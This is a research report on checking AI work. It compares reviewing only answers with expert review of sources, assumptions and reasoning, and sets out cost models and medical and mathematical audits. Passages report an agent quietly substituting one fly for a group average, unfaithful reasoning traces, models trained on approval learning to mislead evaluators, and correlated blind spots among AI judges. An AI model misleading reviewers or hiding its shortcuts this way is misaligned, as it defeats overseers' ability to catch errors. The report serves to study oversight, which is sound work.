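# Checking AI answers versus checking their sources, assumptions and reasoning: what each design catches and what expert review costs

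## Two ways to check AI work

Organisations now give AI systems work that used to go to analysts, lawyers, programmers and researchers, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. That person can check only the result or also check the sources, assumptions and reasoning behind it. Developers face the same choice when they train a model on people's judgements of its output.

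In answer review, the reviewer judges only the final answer or finished product. In full review, a domain expert also checks the sources, assumptions and reasoning behind it. A domain expert is someone qualified to do the task without AI help, such as a tax lawyer for a tax memo or a structural engineer for a load calculation. Answer review is quick, and it seems sufficient when people want only the answer. But the reviewer can accept a wrong answer because it looks right, or miss that a right answer was reached in a way that will fail next time.

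### A brief with three flaws

In an invented example, a town council that leases 60 diesel vans asks an AI system whether to go electric when the lease runs out. The system recommends electric vans in a one-page brief. Each diesel van costs £3,000 a year to run: £1,000 for maintenance and £2,000 for fuel. According to the brief, switching would save 55 per cent of that, or £1,650 per van, and add £500 in lease payments. The fleet manager expected electric vans to be the better choice, and neighbouring councils have already switched, so the recommendation looks right.

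The working behind it has three faults. The system cited a survey of fleet operators for a 25 per cent saving on maintenance, but the survey's figure is 15 per cent. It priced electricity for every van at the depot's cheap night rate without saying so, although a third of the drivers take their vans home and would use public chargers that cost as much as diesel. It also added 25 per cent off maintenance to 30 per cent off fuel to get 55 per cent off the total, but these are percentages of different sums and can't be added. On the system's own figures, the saving is £850, or 28 per cent.

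Correcting all three flaws reduces the saving to £550. Electric vans are still cheaper, but by £50 a year per van instead of £1,150. A small rise in the lease price would reverse the recommendation, and nobody who relied on the brief would expect that.

| Flaw | Check that reveals it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent in place of 15 | Sources | The survey itself, open at the right page |
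| Night-rate charging for every van | Assumptions | Knowledge of where the vans spend the night |
| Adding the two percentages | Reasoning steps | The working, and some arithmetic |

A manager who compares the recommendation with her own expectation will pass the brief. She might notice the bad sum, which is on the page, but answer review gives her no reason to look for it. The deeper checks do not replace one another either. A reviewer who checks the arithmetic but accepts the inputs will fix the sum and keep the wrong survey figure. The charging assumption is probably the hardest of the three errors to find, because it is not on the page. Only someone who knows how the fleet runs would think to ask about it, which is a major reason to have a domain expert do the review.

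### The answer and what it rests on

A reviewer can check the answer, the sources, the assumptions and the reasoning steps. Professional reviewers separated these four long before AI systems wrote briefs. *The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks article on army intelligence, breaks an analytic argument into conclusions, evidence, the logic that links them, assumptions and gaps in the information. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive that governs written analysis across the US intelligence agencies, has separate criteria for the quality of sources, for distinguishing assumptions from evidence, for clear argument and for accurate judgement. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state them when the argument depends on them and explain what follows if they are false, and the van brief does neither.

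UK government analysts follow a similar rule. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) calls for a log that records each assumption, its effect on the result, how reliable it is, who made it and who signed it off. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) separates two kinds of check on the quantitative models that banks use. "Outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with what later happened, while a review of "conceptual soundness" examines the design, assumptions and data choices. The guidance excludes generative AI, so it applies to an AI-written brief only by analogy.

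In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a real case similar to the van brief, from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the results fell within the researchers' tolerance and the agent's work counted as correct. The team discovered the substitution only when they reviewed the steps the agent had taken. With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong figure.

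### What a reviewer compares the answer with

A reviewer needs something to check an answer against. This can be a reference answer that people have accepted as correct, or a test, such as whether code runs. Without either, the reviewer has to rely on their own judgement.

Reference answers are less reliable than they sound. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI models, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, about metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that used it would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

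Tests are limited in a different way, because they cover only what their designers thought to test. The laboratory's tolerance for the fly speeds was a test, and the proxy fly passed it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers overseeing AI agents had a habit of assuming that code was correct once it passed its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single parts of a program.

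Much of the work that people give to AI systems has no answer key or test to check it against. Long texts and pieces of code often have no single correct version, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and there is no answer key for whether a council should lease electric vans. The reviewer has to rely on her own judgement, which can involve very different amounts of work. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a full recomputation from a quick check that can rule out some wrong answers, such as whether energy balances or the sign is right, and from a superficial look at plausibility. A fleet manager who recalculates the saving from the raw costs has much better evidence than one who finds the number reasonable, though both may sign the same form. But she has also redone a good part of the job and lost most of the time that answer review was supposed to save.

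Yeadon's team measured how much a reference answer helps reviewers by having eight AI models review 237 written solutions to 79 of the physics questions. The models could read all of the reasoning, and they reviewed the solutions both without a reference answer and with one that the researchers had labelled as known to be correct. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, rose from 0.637 without the reference answer to 0.796 with it. Guessing scores 0.5. The gain in catching errors came from solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by about 30 percentage points. Yeadon and colleagues found no evidence of improvement on another 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step. Human reviewers may differ in how much they gain from a reference answer, but anyone who checked only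 the final answer would pass those 24 solutions.

### Who reviews, and when

The depth of a check is separate from who does it, though the two are easy to confuse. Under a contract that promises "expert review", an expert may only glance at the conclusion, which is an expensive form of answer review. Conversely, a layperson can compare a quotation with its source, and an AI system can go through a chain of steps. Full review requires both a deep check and an expert reviewer.

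It also helps if the reviewer did not produce the work. Government Analysis Function guidance requires that someone other than the analyst formally assure the analysis. The Federal Reserve wants reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. Work with AI agents often lacks this separation. The user who wants the result must also approve the agent's actions and judge its output, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that this double role wears down the attention that review depends on.

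Reviewers can also choose when to check. Passi and Singh describe auditing after the work, monitoring during it, and "steering", in which users set limits and give instructions before the agent starts. The council could have told the system at the start to list its assumptions, stopped it to check the cost inputs once they were ready, or waited for the finished brief and worked backwards.

Waiting until the work is finished is the most common arrangement, and it can mean a lot of reading. In one study that Passi and Singh cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Checking during the work can take less effort if the expert knows where to look. The lead researcher in the fly laboratory used a simple plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines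 don't alternate, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot doesn't catch every error, though. When an agent moves data between two programming languages, one counting from zero and the other from one, every label can shift by a single video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

Software can also set the order in which a reviewer sees information. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document evaluation tool that requires reviewers to finish their own assessment before they see the AI system's. It then shows them the two side by side, with the system's justification for each criterion, excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses. This is meant to let a reviewer check whether the evidence supports the conclusion without redoing the whole evaluation. The design also guards against overreliance, which means accepting wrong AI output.

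### Approving work and training a model

When an organisation reviews AI work in use, the verdict determines what happens to one piece of work. If the fleet manager approves the van brief, its flaws become escaped errors (errors still present after review), and the council has one bad brief. In training, the verdict becomes feedback that changes the model. A rater who approves the same brief rewards the bad sum along with the recommendation, which makes the model more likely to write similar briefs.

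AI researchers distinguish outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback only on its final answer, from process supervision, which gives it feedback on each reasoning step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* warns that outcome supervision may reward a process people would not endorse. Ought (2022), a research organisation, illustrated the choice with an AI business adviser. Developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to pick whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has the tools to examine them thoroughly. Ought favoured supervising the reasoning steps directly, partly because developers have no outcomes to train on in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research.

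The two settings can overlap. DOCUEVAL logs its reviewers' corrections and feeds them back into the system, so how deeply reviewers check everyday work can affect later output.

In this report, answer review is the weak design and full review is the strong one, and both words describe only the depth of checking. "Weak supervision" in machine learning usually means training on cheap, noisy labels, such as those from hand-written rules. In "weak-to-strong" training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, regardless of how deeply it checks. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) is closer to our usage, but its "weak verification" covers fast internal checks, such as whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly, and its "strong verification" is inspection by the user, who may look only at the output.

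### What a trace can show

Full review often relies on a trace, the written record of the reasoning steps or actions that led to an AI system's answer. For a language model, the trace is usually a chain of thought, which is text the model generates before answering. It reads like a record of the model's internal process but may not be an accurate one.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses it in its instructions to models. An unfaithful trace may give reasons that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did. Experimenters have deliberately caused such omissions by adding a suggestion of a wrong answer to the question or reordering the options in a multiple-choice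 test. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises the finding that these cues could change the models' answers with no corresponding change in the stated reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut. Information should travel from the question through the written reasoning to the answer, but some of it goes straight from question to answer. One test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model was probably not using that reasoning, however well it fits the answer. Suppose the council's request had mentioned that its leader was keen on electric vans. The system might have chosen electric vans for that reason and produced costings to match, and its written reasoning could look the same as if the costings had come first.

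Even where the steps do matter, it is hard to tell from their wording which ones matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut off written solutions to mathematics problems after each step, had the model continue 50 times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. One geometry solution contained two similar sentences about a possible mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to about 94 per cent. When Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text, capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Most of the solutions came from fairly small models, and all were to mathematics problems, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other models and subjects.

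Reviewers can often check an agent's work against a log of the commands that ran and the files that changed, which is better evidence of what the agent did than the model's own account. They would need this kind of evidence to catch the proxy fly. Passi and Singh warn against asking the agent to explain itself afterwards, because such explanations are often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect.

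An expert can still check the written argument. If the survey supports the figure, the vans can charge where the brief assumes they can, and the sums are right, then the case for electric vans is sound, however the model produced it. But the expert still doesn't know why the model produced that argument, so one sound brief is limited evidence about the next.

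## Formal models: what each check can catch and when checking pays

A reviewer can miss an error because she stopped looking too soon, or because she was checking something that could not have revealed it. Extra time helps only if she stopped too soon. Simple formulas separate these two causes and show when checking is worth its cost.

### Errors that answer review cannot reach

Suppose a fraction q of an AI system's outputs is faulty, and answer review can reveal only a fraction a of the faulty ones, called the check's coverage. Then at least q(1 − a) of all outputs pass with an error, however long the reviewers look.

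Among the physics solutions from the previous section, for example, Yeadon and colleagues counted 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong final answer and 24 that reached the right answer through a false step. That makes 107 faulty solutions out of 237, so q is 45 per cent. A perfect answer check would catch only the 83, a coverage of 83/107, or 78 per cent. The other 24 faulty solutions, a tenth of the whole set, would pass, so about one in six of the 154 approved solutions would contain a false step.

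The 78 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. Coverage also varies with the task. None of the three flaws in the van brief changed its recommendation, so answer review would have covered none of them. Not every uncovered error does harm. A false step that still leads to the right number does not affect someone who needs only the number, but it might affect an engineer who reuses the derivation.

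### How long to keep looking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search. It builds on the search theory that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find such an error. Each minute adds less than the one before, so with κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer has a 63 per cent chance of finding the error within 5 minutes and an 86 per cent chance within 10.

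| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of drafts that contain an error | 10 per cent |
| V | Minutes the reviewer spends checking | To be chosen |
| κ | Average minutes to find an error that is there | 5 |
| R | Minutes to repair an error the reviewer finds | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped error costs later | 600 |

Catching an error saves c − R, which is 590 minutes here. When the reviewer starts checking, her chance of finding an error is q/κ per minute, or 2 per cent, so a minute of checking saves almost 12 minutes on average. This saving shrinks as she continues, and she should stop when another minute of checking saves only one minute on average.

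She shouldn't check at all if the error rate q is below the break-even rate, q† = κ/(c − R), because even the first minute of checking wouldn't be worth the time. Above that rate, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the worked case, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an error, and eight or nine of those errors remain after the 12-minute check and any repairs. Without checking, errors would take up an average of 60 minutes per draft. With the check, the average is about 18 minutes, including checking, repairs and the remaining errors.

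### Better AI, same number of escaped errors

In this example, 0.85 per cent of drafts have an escaped error, which is the same as q†. The share equals q† whenever the error rate is above q†, because the reviewer keeps looking until the chance that the draft still contains an error has fallen to q†. With a worse AI system, she takes longer to reach that point.

| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
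|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 17.8 minutes | 0.85 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 12.3 minutes | 0.85 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.8 minutes | 0.85 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | None | 0.5 per cent |

Cutting an AI system's error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore saves over 11 minutes of checking per draft, but just as many errors reach the people who use the work. Quality improves only once the error rate drops below q† and checking stops. Until then, an organisation can reduce escaped errors by making errors easier to find. If links to the sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, q† would also halve, and the best check of a draft with a 10 per cent error rate would take about 8 minutes instead of 12.

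All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose she believes it is 1 per cent when it is 10. She checks for less than a minute and saves about 12 minutes per draft. But errors now escape in 8.5 per cent of drafts, and dealing with them turns that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo shows that overestimating the AI system's reliability by a factor m leads to a loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) per draft, provided the reviewer still checks a little. Underestimating it tenfold loses much less, only about 7 minutes.

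Estimating the true error rate is also expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.85 per cent, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Lijo points to a similar pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. On those figures, using AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Too much trust in AI would explain the result, but so would the fact that little depended on the consultants' answers, and the published data can't show which explanation is right.

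### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, because an experimenter can control what it is told about the error rate. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from the accounts of three companies, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a complete check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a complete check was worthwhile whenever the error rate was above 4.5 per cent.

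When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup caught far more errors than the average later one. The search formula fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, but each percentage is based on only 25 faulty drafts.

When the reviewer knew the true error rate and could choose how much to check, it checked more as the rate rose. Under the formula, this increase should be gradual, but in 96 per cent of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 per cent it skipped the check three times out of four, and at 10 per cent or more it always made all nine lookups.

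Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 drafts from a set with a 30 per cent error rate and told it the rate was 3 per cent. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. By the times given in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Lijo also tried telling it to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3 per cent figure unverified but checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the figure whenever it opened a line that exposed a planted error, so the errors survived because it hadn't looked.

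This is good evidence that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer stop checking. We can conclude little from it about people, whose instructions don't usually state the cost of each check. It also doesn't test the claim about better AI systems, because nine lookups were enough to find every error, whereas in the formula some chance of missing an error remains however long the reviewer searches.

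### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume at most one error per draft, but the van brief had three. They also assume that reviewers raise no false alarms, that every repair is sound, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and reads the whole draft. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, errors go undetected in 0.77 per cent of drafts when the error rate is 10 per cent and in 0.60 per cent when it is 30 per cent. Slightly more errors would therefore get through with a better AI system.

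The search formula may also be wrong. Lijo tried two other curves for how detection grows with time. The logarithmic rule for checking time failed under both, and the rate of escaped errors was no longer constant. But Lijo proves that too much trust never makes the work slower or better, whatever the detection curve.

In organisations, the most doubtful assumption is probably that the reviewer weighs all the harm an undetected error would do, since that harm often falls on a client or colleague. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to do a task herself, use AI without checking the result, or use AI and check it. She weighs her own rewards and effort, which differ from her employer's.

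With their illustrative values, a better AI system can make the work worse. Take a worker who succeeds 75 per cent of the time by herself and can't spot the AI system's errors. Doing the task takes her 1 unit of effort, and success is worth 14 units more to her than failure. If the AI system succeeds 65 per cent of the time, using it would lose her 1.4 units in expected success, so she does the work herself. If it improves to 70 per cent, the loss falls to 0.7 units, less than the effort she saves, so she hands the task over and her success rate drops from 75 to 70 per cent. Workers who check well gain from the same improvement. A small difference in ability can move someone abruptly from one way of working to another.

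Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. By their measure, the clinician alone was right in 17 cases and the AI system in 14. With AI, the clinician was right in 15 and took about a third less time. The fitted chance of detecting an AI error was only 9 per cent. With so few cases, the exercise shows how to estimate the model's parameters, and they don't offer it as a test of the model.

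### Adding coverage to the time model

Under Lijo's formula, a reviewer who looks for long enough finds every error. Answer review can miss some errors however long the reviewer looks, so it makes sense to combine the two calculations. The extension below is this report's own, and nobody has tested it.

Suppose the check covers a share a of errors, and the reviewer finds those at the usual speed but never finds the rest. The chance of detection becomes a(1 − exp(−V/κ)). Minimising the total cost as before gives a break-even error rate of q†/a and a best checking time of κ ln(aq/q†). At that checking time, the share of drafts with an escaped error is q(1 − a) + q†. The first term is the errors the check doesn't cover, and the second is the covered errors that would cost too much to keep looking for.

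In the table, answer review has 78 per cent coverage, the figure from the physics solutions. Full review has complete coverage but takes twice as long to find an error, because the expert has to open sources and question assumptions. The other values come from the worked case.

| | Answer review (a = 78 per cent, κ = 5) | Full review (a = 100 per cent, κ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Best checking time | 11.1 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
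| Drafts with an escaped error | 3.1 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Total cost per draft, including repairs and escaped errors | 30.3 minutes | 28.7 minutes |

With these numbers the choice is close, and answer review would come out ahead if the expert's time cost more than an ordinary reviewer's. Full review does much better when the stakes are higher. If an escaped error caused a loss of 100 hours instead of 10, the totals would be about 163 minutes for answer review and 52 for full review, because spending more time on answers can't catch the errors that answer review doesn't cover.

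Coverage also changes the conclusion about better AI systems. If the error rate under answer review fell from 10 to 5 per cent, escaped errors would fall from 3.1 to 2.0 per cent of drafts, assuming coverage stayed the same. Real experts don't have complete coverage either, and the comparison treats every error as equally harmful, although a false step behind a right answer may well do less damage than a wrong answer.

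### When training rewards approval

Coverage may change if developers train an AI system on reviewers' verdicts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems behave as intended. The researchers worry that developers will use AI agents' research to decide whether the next AI system is safe.

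Some of that research has no clear standard of success, and people misjudge it in consistent ways. Training on their approval penalises the errors they notice and rewards the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are mostly the kind that reviewers overlook. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might tip off the AI system being tested by naming the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py" (scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

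This could happen without any increase in escaped errors. Suppose training removed nine in ten of the physics solutions with wrong answers but none of the 24 with hidden errors. The number of faulty solutions would fall from 107 to about 32, and the coverage of answer review would fall from 78 to about 26 per cent, but answer review would still miss the same 24. Users would be worse off only if training also made errors more convincing, or if reviewers who rarely saw an error stopped looking carefully.

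There is some evidence that training can make errors more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on rewards that imitated human judgements, then had people judge answers from before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On reading questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. In the programming tests, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

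The evaluators had three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes for a program. They had the source but barely had time to read it, so their task was much closer to answer review than to full review. The models are also several generations old. The study shows that the effect can occur under a common training method, but not how large it is in current systems or when experts have time to check.

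Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they name two developments that would weaken their case. AI systems might transfer skills learned on tasks people can judge to tasks people can't, and reviewers might give more reliable feedback if hard judgements were broken into smaller ones. They also propose a test in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them with AI help. If reviewers caught as large a share of the errors in work from approval-trained systems as in other work, the claim that training concentrates errors in reviewers' blind spots would have little support.

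The argument is also weaker where mistakes come to light safely later. The council would see from its electricity bills that the brief had the charging costs wrong, but a developer that wrongly judged an AI system safe might not find out until the system had done serious harm.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about errors that occur together. Ten papers may each suggest that an AI system is safe, but if they all depend on the same mistaken theory, they provide little more evidence than one. Similarly, a second reviewer with the same blind spot as the first takes extra time but misses the same errors.

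Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges that chose the better of two responses. In a group of ten, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard statistical approximation treats n judges with average error correlation ρ as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

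Earlier work found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were still correlated with those of decision models, a separate type of AI judge, so using a different kind of judge may not help much.

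The cause is less clear. Bowkis and colleagues point to shared data and training methods, among other things. But when Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models to choose better between responses, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, but on one of the two datasets, the majority vote of the three leading models was still right more often than that of the mixed group.

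Shared errors also affect which work most needs a second check. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated how often the majority is wrong when nine AI agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2 per cent of cases. If shared flawed evidence makes each agent wrong 80 per cent of the time in one case out of ten, the majority is wrong in almost 12 per cent of cases overall.

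In this example, an organisation that can check only some of the votes does best to check the close ones. But if the flawed evidence misleads each agent 90 per cent of the time, checking close votes does worse than checking at random, and the organisation should check unanimous votes first. The calculation assumes that the checker is almost always right even when the agents' evidence is flawed, which would not be true of a checker who relies on the same evidence.

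## Expert audits: right answers with faulty reasoning or unsupported sources

The formulas in the previous section use the coverage of answer review as an input. Experts can measure this coverage by examining the reasoning or sources behind AI answers they already know to be right or wrong. Researchers have run such audits in mathematics, medicine and news. The audits use different standards, so a rate from one field doesn't apply to another.

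### Competition mathematics

In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 204 competition problems to two AI models trained with outcome supervision, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. For 146 of the problems, the solution ends in a number or expression that software could compare with a reference answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then read the models' reasoning alongside the official solutions. They passed a solution only if every step followed from the problem and earlier steps, and three of them reviewed each label in turn.

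The models gave the right answer to 117 of the 146 problems (80 per cent). Only 58 of those 117 answers (49.6 per cent) had sound reasoning behind them. The table gives the split by problem set. In its last column, a solution is faulty if its answer is wrong or its reasoning is unsound.

| Problem set | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | Faulty solutions an answer check would catch |
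|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 | 7 of 31 (23 per cent) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 | 18 of 31 (58 per cent) |
| OpenMathReasoning, a dataset from Nvidia | 56 | 52 | 30 | 4 of 26 (15 per cent) |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 29 of 88 (33 per cent) |

The answer check catches the largest share of faulty solutions on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, because the models got more of those answers wrong. On the two easier sets, the models nearly always reached the right answer, so most of their faulty solutions would have passed. If this pattern holds more widely, then as an AI system's answers improve, an answer check will catch a shrinking share of its remaining faults.

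The figure of half the right answers depends on a strict standard. Logical fallacies made up 59.8 per cent of the main errors in flawed solutions and guessing 34.1 per cent. "Guessing" here includes trying a few cases, spotting a pattern and stating it as the answer without proof. In many olympiad problems, finding the answer this way is easy, and the marks are for proving that no other answer works. A solution with a missing proof and one with a false statement both fail under this standard, although the first may be good enough for someone who needs only the number.

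The article also gives two conflicting meanings for the figure 57.7 per cent. In the introduction, it is the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that contain flaws, but in the results it is the share of right answers with sound reasoning. According to the results, 22 of the 52 right answers in that set, or 42 per cent, had flawed reasoning.

The remaining 58 problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to compare and someone has to read the argument. Guo and colleagues cite work by Petrov and others on the 2025 US olympiad, which found that AI models struggled to write full proofs. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so the zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad is weak evidence about current ones. Among the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues studied in 2026, about one in six of those with right answers contained a false step.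 That is a much smaller share, but the subject, the models and the marking rules all differ. Measuring how far the gap has closed would require marking a newer model's solutions to the same problems by the same rules.

### Medical reasoning

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with vision, an OpenAI model that reads images as well as text, on 207 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a medical picture quiz. The model chose the right option 81.6 per cent of the time. Physicians scored 77.8 per cent without reference material, a difference that could be due to chance, and 95.2 per cent when they could look things up.

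The researchers asked the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each under its own heading. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, judged the three parts with access to the journal's answer and explanation. They found a flaw in at least one part for 60 of the 169 right answers (35.5 per cent). The image description was flawed for 27.2 per cent of right answers, the reasoning for 12.4 per cent and the medical knowledge for 8.9 per cent. If the 38 wrong answers also count as faulty, checking only the answers would have caught 38 of 98 faulty responses, or 39 per cent.

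Some of these flaws are more serious than others. In one case the model correctly identified malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease. In another it picked the right answer without a sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, a condition that shares a key sign but has a very different cause. The marking scale's middle grade, "partially correct", allowed for minor inaccuracies and missing details, and the headline figure doesn't show how many of the 60 flawed explanations received that grade.

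Physicians also disagreed about what counted as a flaw. Only one physician judged each question in the main analysis, but Jin and colleagues had other physicians review the 34 internal medicine cases again. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 for reasoning, 0.56 for medical knowledge and 0.47 for image descriptions, where flaws were most common.

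The count of hidden flaws may still be too low. Across the nine specialties, physicians who scored higher on the quiz also tended to find more of these flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.92. This is limited evidence, because it comes from only nine people who answered different questions, but it suggests that weaker reviewers missed flaws even when they had the official explanation.

In an older audit of a model that was usually wrong, checking the answers would have caught most of the reasoning errors. For *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), one medical expert examined 50 chains of thought that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote for US medical licensing questions. Only 16 led to the right answer. The expert found a reasoning error in two of those 16 and in 29 of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, so an answer check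 would have caught 29 of the 31 chains with a reasoning error. Four of the 16 also showed wrong or insufficient knowledge, and one misread the question. The sample is tiny, but like the olympiad results, it suggests that answer checks catch a larger share of reasoning errors when the model is weaker.

More recent medical work puts more effort into defining good reasoning. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), ten medical experts agreed on step-by-step rationales for 500 difficult questions. Experts then scored the reasoning of twelve models. In the published example, a model recognised hospital-acquired pneumonia but named the wrong bacterium, and got credit for two of the three steps in the experts' rationale. The models' average scores ranged from 0.453 to 0.759.

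Those averages combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many flaws an answer check would have missed. A model might also lose credit for leaving out a step it didn't need to spell out. The study does show how much a written standard helps a reviewer. AI judges without the experts' rationales scored every model between 0.823 and 0.907, far above the experts' marks, and their scores correlated only weakly with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27). With the rationales, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87.

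Expert marking took 3,708 minutes on average, or almost 62 hours. The article isn't explicit about what this average covers, but if it is one model's answers to all 500 questions, each answer took a little over seven minutes. Writing the rationales took additional time.

Examining only the wrong answers takes less expert time. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 100 medical exam questions, and it got 93 right. A clinician then analysed the other seven. In one, the model correctly recognised a blocked artery in a limb but went straight to surgery, skipping the blood thinner that should come first. This kind of analysis can explain why answers go wrong, but like answer review, it misses faulty reasoning behind correct answers.

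### Sources behind news answers

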